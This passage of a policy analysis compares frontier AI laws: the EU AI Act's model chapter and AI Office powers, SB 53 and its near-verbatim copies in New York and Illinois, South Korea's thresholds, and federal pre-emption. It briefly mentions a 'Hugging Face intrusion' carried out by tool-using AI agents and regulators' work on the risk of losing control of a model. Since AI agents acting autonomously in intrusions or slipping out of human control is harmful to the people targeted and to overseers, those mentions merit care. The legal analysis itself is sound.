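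Caputo objects to the chapter's focus on "models" rather than "systems" or AI in general. He thinks the choice was reasonable when the negotiators made it but is becoming a problem as systems and agents replace models alone as sources of risk. He adds that the act's count of "cumulative" training compute covers gains from reasoning at the time of use only if one stretches the language quite far.

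Suppose a developer releases a model and a second company turns it into an agent by adding software that lets it run for days, use a browser and spend money. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second company has used none, so it would not normally become the model's provider. Its product is a system, and the company has few duties for it unless its purpose is on the high-risk list. The first developer remains responsible for the model but may know nothing about the added software.

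The code addresses this by asking signatories to take into account the systems and software into which others may foreseeably integrate a model, and the computing power available when the model runs. This works for foreseeable agents, but it depends on the model's developer guessing what others will build.

Part of the trouble comes from definitions the EU shares with many other lawmakers. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term, but only 43 of an AI model. It traced most of the definitions in standards and regulations back to the OECD. It also notes that regulators often define a subtype such as "general-purpose AI model" without defining "AI model", as the EU did.

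Their own proposal separates the trained model from the product built around it, as engineers usually do. They apply it to a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, over obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the developers of the underlying model because the added components had drawn out the behavior. By that reasoning, the agent company in the example would be responsible for its own software. The AI Act could make this distinction, since it defines a "general-purpose AI system" separately from the model, but it attaches few duties to that term.

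Caputo wrote in 2025, when many researchers thought that larger training runs were giving diminishing returns. His argument about agents does not depend on that view. The Hugging Face intrusion, in which the agents used tools and worked together, supports his argument.

### A second enforcer

National authorities enforce the act's rules on most high-risk systems, just as they enforce the rules on toys and machinery. That arrangement would have worked badly for frontier models, because 27 countries would each have needed staff able to test them. The negotiators instead gave the Commission exclusive power over the providers of general-purpose models, which it exercises through the AI Office it set up in 2024. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15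 million, whichever is higher.

Withdrawal and recall are remedies from product-safety law. They work for a model that customers use through the developer's own servers, because the developer can switch it off. If the developer has published the weights, thousands of people may have copies that nobody can recall.

The AI Office has since taken over part of the older regime. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, makes the office solely responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or group that made the model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. Exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure, and systems provided by police forces and banks. For the systems it oversees, the office has "all the powers of a market surveillance authority". Its officials can enter business premises in the EU,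 copy records, question staff and seal rooms. The office can also make a company's promises binding, charge a company that has broken the rules for the cost of supervision, and impose periodic penalties until the company complies.

If a frontier developer sells a hiring assistant that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises the assistant and the model, and the developer reports serious incidents to the office on Article 73's timetable. If another company builds a hiring assistant on the same model, a national authority supervises that assistant and the AI Office supervises the model. A national authority that suspects the frontier developer of a violation can ask the office to act, and the office has four months to say whether it will.

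Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus was published in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* records that the AI Office's new responsibility and powers began to apply on 2 August. The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models also began that day.

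The law limits what the Commission can do with these powers at first in two ways. Providers that released a model before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into line, so the early cases can only concern newer models. For AI systems, the office must also send a company its preliminary findings before ruling against it. Meanwhile, according to Schwab and colleagues, the Commission has awarded five contracts for outside expertise on systemic risks. One is with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, to help the office assess the risk of losing control of a model.

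The Commission first wrote the act to regulate high-risk systems, but the amendments postponed the main duties for those systems. The duties moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, both parts of the product-safety machinery. The Commission can now fine developers of frontier models, but the maker of a biased hiring tool cannot yet be fined for breaching the high-risk requirements.

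### What the older law gave and what it cost

The main argument for building on the early law is that it saved time. Negotiators were able to agree on binding rules for frontier models about a year after ChatGPT appeared because the proposal already had a legal basis, rules on foreign companies, a penalty system, and negotiators in place. The June 2024 European Parliament elections gave them a deadline, since an unfinished act would have passed to a new Parliament with other priorities. The duties on models applied from August 2025, almost two months before Newsom signed SB 53.

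Adding new rules to a broad bill can also endanger the rest of it. In late 2023, the dispute over foundation models put the whole act at risk, including rules on hiring and credit that the governments had largely settled. Broad bills are also not guaranteed to pass. Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, and Chile's since 2024.

The EU has had to explain and supplement the general-purpose chapter almost continually, which counts against adding it to the AI Act. It needed guidelines to identify a general-purpose model, and a code to list the systemic risks, set reporting deadlines and cover the surrounding software. But only some of the chapter's defects come from reusing earlier law. The terms "serious incident" and "placing on the market" came from product safety and fit catastrophic risk poorly. The negotiators wrote "systemic risk", the 10^25 presumption and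 the definition of a general-purpose model for the new chapter in 2023, so a separate frontier law drafted in the same months would probably have had the same problems with those three.

The supplements also have less legal force than the text they correct. A provider may use the code to show that it complies, but the omnibus describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and removes the Commission's power to approve them by a formal implementing act. A provider can claim a presumption of conformity only by following an official harmonized standard, and Schwab and colleagues found none yet for general-purpose models. Meta, which declined to sign the code in 2025, must report "without undue delay" like any other provider, but it has not promised to do so within five days.

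The early law seems to have helped get frontier rules enacted, but made their content somewhat worse. The problem is worst where negotiators reused a term without reconsidering its definition, as with "serious incident".

### Twenty other jurisdictions, and South Korea

Schwab and colleagues studied how jurisdictions that host no frontier developer govern these models. Their working paper covers legal texts and guidance published by 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, counting the EU as one and leaving out the United States and China. They acknowledge that the EU scores high partly because they based their categories in part on the EU act.

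Of the 101 laws, guidelines and strategies judged relevant, 42 define general-purpose AI or something equivalent. Only 5 of the 20 legally binding documents do. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, only 4 describe a system in the EU's sense, and most of the others are unclear on this point. When the definition is unclear, a developer often can't tell whether a rule applies to training a model or to using a product built on it.

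Borrowing is even more common among institutions. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI, and nearly four in five existed before taking on that role. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates models, only the EU has one that can act on its findings.

A reporting channel borrowed from an earlier law comes with its old triggers, so a rule written for data breaches will miss even a serious AI failure if it exposes no personal data. These triggers can be changed, and Schwab and colleagues found two countries that did so. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from generative AI or deepfakes, and India's cyber-response agency added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that firms must report within six hours.

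Other countries have mostly copied the older half of the EU act. Outside South Korea, they have borrowed its classification of high-risk systems by use, and no jurisdiction in the study has adopted the EU's class of general-purpose models by name. This is some evidence of lock-in across borders, though countries without frontier developers may simply have more use for rules on deployment.

South Korea is the best comparison because it put both kinds of risk into a single statute from the start. Its Framework Act of 2025 sets duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, and safety duties for the most powerful models. A 2026 decree sets the threshold for the safety duties at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure, and the model must also be state of the art and pose severe enough risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed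 to carry systemic risk in the EU but is not covered by the Korean safety duties.

Adding models late may not be the main cause of the EU's difficulties, because South Korea, which didn't add them late, avoided only some of the same problems. Its threshold works with a definition designed for it, but neither the act nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents, and the act doesn't name catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. The act puts its duties on "AI business operators", a category that includes both developers and deployers, so it separates the two less clearly than the EU does.

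The only Korean reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for the financial sector. Under these, banks and other financial companies should tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident could become systemic, even before any harm occurs. This is more demanding than the EU's code on near misses, but it applies to companies that use AI, not to model developers. In the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for operators of models above the threshold, which may fill part of the gap.

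## What copying saves and what it fixes in place

The EU's negotiators saved time by adding frontier rules to a bill that was already under negotiation. The American states are a cleaner test of what copying saves, because New York and Illinois copied most of the text of a finished law, California's SB 53. The three states' governors signed their versions in a little over nine months.

### How SB 53's text spread

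| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025 | Hochul approved the first RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition of amendments | The frontier text became public on 13 May 2026 |
| Signature | 29 September 2025 | 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Time between | 265 days | 98 days | 54 days |
| SB 53's twelve definitions | The original | All twelve, almost word for word | Closely similar, except for "artificial intelligence" |

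The California dates in FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) understate how much work the law took. Wiener had sought frontier rules since he introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about twenty months before SB 53 became law. Much of SB 53's content was also added late. The state Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May 2025, before he added the transparency and incident-reporting duties. It approved the final text 29–8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

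The official record makes Illinois's legislative process look longer than it was. SB 315 began on 24 January 2025 as a bill to amend another act, and a Senate floor amendment later replaced its whole text (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, 2026). Counting from that date gives 528 days, nearly ten times the actual length. The Senate passed the new text 52–5 (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026), and the House passed it unanimously (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

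New York's amended act defines sixteen terms, twelve of which are SB 53's. The other four are "person" and the names of the offices that run the law. The New York State Senate's text also repeats SB 53's ten topics for a safety framework in the same order, its seven basic facts for a transparency report, and several of its legislative findings. Illinois's overlap is harder to count. Davis Wright Tremaine describes its definition of catastrophic risk as virtually identical to the other two states', and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls all three states' definitions nearly identical. The clear exception is "artificial intelligence", which Illinois takes from its voice and likeness law.

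New York's drafters also made a mistake while copying. California's act puts the duty to send the state summaries of internal-use risk in section 22757.12, and its public-records exemption refers to that section. New York moved the duty to section 1422 but left its exemption pointing to section 1421, the counterpart of California's 22757.12. Someone who requested a developer's summaries could therefore argue that the exemption doesn't cover them, though a court would probably apply it anyway because the legislature's intention is evident.

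### Who saved what

Politicians and companies mostly described the benefit of copying as a common standard. When Newsom signed SB 53, he called it a blueprint for other states (Future of Privacy Forum). Hochul said that New York's law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a federal law but called the combination of the two states a big step in the right direction. By 2026 OpenAI was calling the process "reverse federalism" (MultiState), and it published a governance framework designed to meet all three states' requirements on the day the Illinois House voted. At the Illinois signing, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Daily Herald).

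A large developer saves money this way because it can write one framework instead of three. Copying also made it easier for legislators to reach agreement. New York's legislature passed its own text in June 2025, and Governor Hochul then took nearly all the time the state constitution allowed before she acted. California's wording gave both sides a compromise that the largest companies had already accepted. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic testified in favor of the bill.

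It is less clear that copying saved much staff time. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (2019), Jansa, Hansen and Gray compared the wording of state laws on the same subjects. They found that less professional legislatures, meaning those with shorter sessions, lower pay and fewer staff, copy more text from other states. They argue that legislatures gain more from copying when they lack the resources to write their own laws. New York and Illinois have some of the best-resourced legislatures in the country, so a lack of staff doesn't explain their copying well. They probably copied to reduce bargaining.

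Something like staff hours per bill would measure drafting effort directly, but legislatures don't normally publish those hours. Calendar days and shared wording can't replace them, because a bill can sit untouched for months and a drafter can spend a week deciding to copy one sentence. The 54 days in Illinois also have other explanations, including company support, a sponsor with a package of eight AI bills, and the end of the spring session.

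These savings also came from copying a frontier law, so they show little about whether present-harm laws made SB 53 easier to write.

### The sources of SB 53, part by part

The table shows which of the four kinds of source contributed to each main part of SB 53, judging by the evidence in earlier sections. "Main" marks the most likely source of the part's substance, and "some" marks a smaller contribution.

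| Part of SB 53 | Present-harm AI law | Earlier frontier bills and orders | General law | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of an AI model | Main | Some | | |
| Definition of a foundation model | | Main | | |
| 10^26 threshold | | Main | | |
| Revenue threshold | | | Main, on weak evidence | |
| Catastrophic risk | | Main | Some | |
| Frontier AI framework | | Some | | Main |
| Transparency report | Some | | | Main |
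| Rules on false statements and broken promises | | Some | Main | |
| Redactions | | Main | | |
| Whistleblower chapter | | Some | Main | |
| Critical safety incidents | | Main | Some | |
| Office that receives reports | | | Main | |
| Enforcement by the Attorney General | | Some | Main | |
| CalCompute | | Main | | |

Present-harm law is the main source of one of the act's fourteen parts, the definition of AI, and it supplied the publication trigger for a second. The definition hardly affects which models the act covers. Dividing the act differently would change the count, but present-harm law would probably still rank last among the sources.

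General law contributed much more to SB 53 than earlier AI law did. The whistleblower chapter would have been considerably harder to write without the Labor Code, which supplied its burden of proof and its hotline. If earlier law made SB 53 easier to write, employment and consumer law probably helped more than AI law.

### Compliance systems and copied text

In *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting* (1997), the law professors Marcel Kahan and Michael Klausner described two benefits that help explain why companies keep using standard contract terms. Learning benefits come from past use, because lawyers already know a familiar term and courts may have interpreted it. Network benefits come from other companies' future use, which will produce more court rulings and more experienced advisers. Either benefit can lead a company to keep a term that suits it less well than a new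 one would.

Developers benefit when several states share a statute. Crowell & Moring advises them to build a single compliance program for all three states. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of AI startups, argued that Illinois's audits violated the principle of "three states all following the same framework" (quoted by Schweikert), but Illinois required the audits anyway.

Illinois's choice suggests that once companies have built compliance systems, states are less likely to change definitions than duties. A company that hires an auditor for Illinois can still comply with California's law as before. If Illinois had redefined a critical safety incident, the same event might have been reportable in one state and not in the other, and every developer would have needed two procedures. New York and Illinois both changed deadlines, penalties and offices but kept the thresholds and the definition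 of an incident.

Colorado's 2024 act is the best test of whether compliance spending alone can protect a law. Technology companies criticised the act's scope and feasibility, and a special legislative session in August 2025 postponed it. The governor's office then led a working group of legislators, companies, consumers and school districts, whose March 2026 draft became the basis for a replacement. According to Cooley (2026), the draft removed the requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and incident reports to the Attorney General, along with the separate duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In late April Cooley was still advising companies to prepare for the old act, and Governor Polis signed its replacement three weeks later. Companies had presumably spent money preparing for the old act, but that didn't lead them to defend it.

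Other early laws proved easy to change too. Utah enacted an AI disclosure law in 2024 and narrowed it in 2025, according to Cooley, partly by requiring disclosure only when consumers clearly ask for it or the interaction is high-risk. California postponed its law on labelling AI-generated content from January to August 2026. Apart from Colorado's concept of a consequential decision, present-harm law has hardly become fixed even in its own field, so it is unlikely to lock in frontier law.

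Copying also makes a definition harder to correct, because once three states share it, correcting it everywhere takes three separate acts. Developers will ask each state to wait for the others, and the first state to act loses the common standard that its own governor praised. Because of the copying, the gap that let the Hugging Face intrusion go unreported under California's law exists, or soon will, in all three states. Still, a company can want changes to a law it already complies with, as OpenAI did when it asked California to strengthen SB 53.

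The states also lack a procedure for updating their laws together. California's Department of Technology must consider international standards and federal rules when it reviews SB 53's thresholds, and must seek comments from government bodies and others. The act doesn't mention other states' laws.

### Court rulings

A court can settle what a definition means, and its ruling can influence other states that use the same wording. American courts often presume that a legislature that copies another state's statute also accepts the interpretation that state's courts had already given it. That presumption has little effect here, because New York and Illinois copied California's SB 53 within months, before any significant case law could exist. A later California ruling would be persuasive but not binding in the other two states, though judges there would have a strong reason to follow it if the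 wording were the same.

Such rulings may be slow to come, because only attorneys general can sue for the penalties and the laws cover few companies. Until then, officials' interpretations will matter more. When California's Office of Emergency Services concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, it gave other developers an argument for not reporting similar events. That conclusion doesn't bind a court, but an Attorney General who later sought penalties for a similar failure to report would have to explain why the state's position had changed.

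### Federal pre-emption

The federal government can override, or pre-empt, state laws, and the definition it uses determines which ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Cavello and colleagues trace the moratorium bill's automated-decision language to the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 proposal to make companies check such systems for bias. The wording is even closer to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. Both the bill and the local law describe a computational process that issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. Local Law 144 uses the phrase to define which tools need an audit, and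 the moratorium would have used nearly the same phrase to block that requirement.

The three terms would have reached different laws. "AI models" alone would have covered SB 53, which was then halfway through the legislature. "Automated decision systems" would have covered laws on older software, such as a credit formula based on ordinary statistics, which a state might regulate without calling it AI. If Congress had used only the automated-decision phrase, SB 53 would probably not have been covered, because a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent isn't issuing a simplified output to influence a decision. The moratorium put both kinds of law in one clause, although their supporters had mostly worked separately.

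Federal pre-emption of state AI laws failed once, in the 99–1 vote, but the attempt has continued in other forms. A December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. Crowell & Moring doubts that the commission could do this without clearer authority from Congress. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pre-empt state laws that regulate AI development, unduly burden lawful activity that uses AI, or penalise developers for what third parties do with their models. A test based on development would affect frontier laws most, because they regulate development. A law about employers who use hiring tools would be more likely to survive.

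SB 53 accepts equivalent federal rules on incident reports, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. But Illinois's version accepts a federal standard only if that standard also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

States have also restricted their own cities. SB 53 overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025, but only those specifically about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Illinois's clause both as reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state and as prohibiting cities from regulating AI. If the broader description is accurate, Illinois's frontier law would also block local rules on present harms, such as a Chicago version of New York City's bias-audit law.

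### The frontier laws' own fixed points

Drafters of frontier AI laws themselves chose the threshold of 10^26 operations and the requirement that a catastrophe arise from "a single incident". These choices may prove harder to undo than anything the drafters copied from earlier laws.

Three states now use the threshold, which has outlasted the federal order that introduced it. But it is also the most criticized part of these laws. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* generally praises SB 53 but objects that a fixed number will gradually stop matching the abilities it stands for, because training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. Four years at that rate brings three doublings, so a developer could then match a model trained at today's threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of that threshold.

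Kudon has the opposite worry, that the threshold will cover too much. He told legislators that smaller companies that adapt large open models can fall within the definition. He also expects $500 million in revenue to become a low bar as the industry grows. Crowell & Moring cites a forecast that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold gets a yearly official review in California.

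Neither California's act nor New York's explains when related events count as a single incident. Suppose thieves leave a stolen model running unattended and use it to take $20 million from each of 60 companies over one summer, a total of $1.2 billion. If the thefts are one incident, they exceed the $1 billion line in the definition of catastrophic risk, and the developer has to report them. If they are 60 incidents, each falls far below it. The question matters in practice because California's lawsuit against OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents.

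The test also affects more than reporting, because a developer's framework, its risk summaries, the ban on false statements and the protection for employees who warn of danger all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A large developer could properly leave slow, accumulating harm out of its framework and summaries. There is a case for the limit, since a company can't easily foresee the combined effect of its customers' use of a model over several years, and a single event is simpler to identify. But California's yearly review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so this little-noticed phrase is probably less likely to change than an unpopular number with a scheduled review.

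### Ways of revising a definition

California weakened the method for updating its definitions each time it rewrote its frontier AI bill. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to change by regulation which models the law covered. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General a similar power over the definition of a developer. Under the final act, the Department of Technology makes recommendations instead. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this last change among the amendments meant to address opponents' concerns.

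Opponents had reason to dislike the Attorney General's power, because the same official would have decided which companies the law covered and then sued them. Leaving the decision to elected legislators avoids that but is slow. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. If the legislature passed a bill based on it that year, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than two years after Newsom signed SB 53. Reason Foundation questions whether the department can persuade the legislature at all.

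The department can propose more than a new threshold. The governor's working group advised policymakers to keep a way to replace the measures themselves, as well as update their values, and the committee reads SB 53 as allowing recommendations based on what models can do. Federal policy may also influence the review, because SB 53 tells the department to align with definitions in federal law or regulation where that suits the act's purposes. According to Crowell & Moring, a Trump administration order on voluntary rules for frontier models sets no computing threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency choose which models are covered. It isn't clear that a voluntary scheme counts as federal law or regulation. The review must also aim for criteria that outsiders can check, and they may not be able to check an intelligence agency's decision.

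New York's office can make rules, but section 1429 doesn't mention changing definitions, and an agency generally can't rewrite a number the legislature put in a statute. The office could still clarify the single-incident test with a rule that a connected series of attacks counts as one incident. This would interpret the act without amending it, though a developer could challenge the interpretation in court. From January 2028 the office must also publish a yearly report that includes any recommended updates to the act, and these aren't limited to three definitions as California's review is.

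Another option is to avoid defining AI. Nicholas Garcia, one of the handbook's editors, argues in its closing chapter that many laws have aims that don't depend on whether a system counts as AI. Discrimination and unsafe products, for example, existed long before AI. He warns that rules tied to a technology can favor whatever design legislators happened to understand. His example is early internet copyright law, which assumed that central companies could remove material on request and so worked poorly for peer-to-peer networks. Colorado's replacement law partly followed this approach by dropping the words "artificial intelligence".

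A technology-neutral law can't do everything SB 53 does. A ban on helping someone make a nerve agent can apply to any person using any means, but a duty to publish a safety framework before anything goes wrong has to identify who must publish. Garcia's more modest observation, that companion terms often determine what a definition covers and may sometimes be sufficient alone, fits SB 53 better. Its drafters could have defined a foundation model as software trained on a broad data set and left out the borrowed sentence about AI. The act would cover practically the same models, and lawyers would have one less argument about whether a "model" is a "system".

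Leaving AI out of a law can also protect the law from pre-emption. The 2025 moratorium made an exception for generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology. California's suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, so it would have been much more likely to qualify for that exception than a claim under SB 53.

### Competition for attention

Some critics worry more about legislators' limited time than about definitions. In a 2023 statement, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected to an open letter calling for a pause in training powerful AI. They argued that talk of hypothetical future dangers distracts from harms companies already cause, such as exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. Their objection is relevant to lock-in because a legislature that has passed a frontier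 law may feel that it has dealt with AI.

In 2026, Illinois passed its frontier law almost without opposition in the same month that Colorado repealed the country's most ambitious law on AI discrimination. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill partly because it focused on the most capable models and the worst potential harms. A company might reasonably prefer a transparency law that covers a few large developers to a law that lets the state examine every hiring tool built on its products.

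Bill counts suggest that frontier AI bills don't crowd out other AI legislation. MultiState tracks thousands of state AI bills and classes only a handful each session as safety bills about catastrophic harm. California enacted 18 AI laws in 2023 and 2024, according to Cooley, and frontier bills didn't displace them. Industry objections to Colorado's AI act are also enough to explain its repeal. None of this measures senior legislators' time, which is probably the scarcest resource, so the evidence weakens the crowding-out claim but doesn't refute it.

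The evidence on public opinion is better. *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation. People can easily worry about two things at once, but a committee may not have time to hear two bills, so the result applies only partly to legislatures.

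In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a way for people worried about AI's present harms to cooperate with people worried about the long term. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people settle on a practical measure while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. They suggested that both groups could support policies such as protecting the integrity of public debate, because both need it.

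The proposal works well for enforcement powers. A power to demand a company's assessments, like the one in Colorado's 2024 act, would help an Attorney General investigate a biased hiring tool or help California find out that a developer had skipped a promised test for biological weapons risks. Supporters of SB 53 and supporters of Colorado's act could both campaign for this power without agreeing on which danger is worse. The proposal works less well for definitions, because a drafter defining "single incident" or "consequential decision" must decide which harms the law covers.
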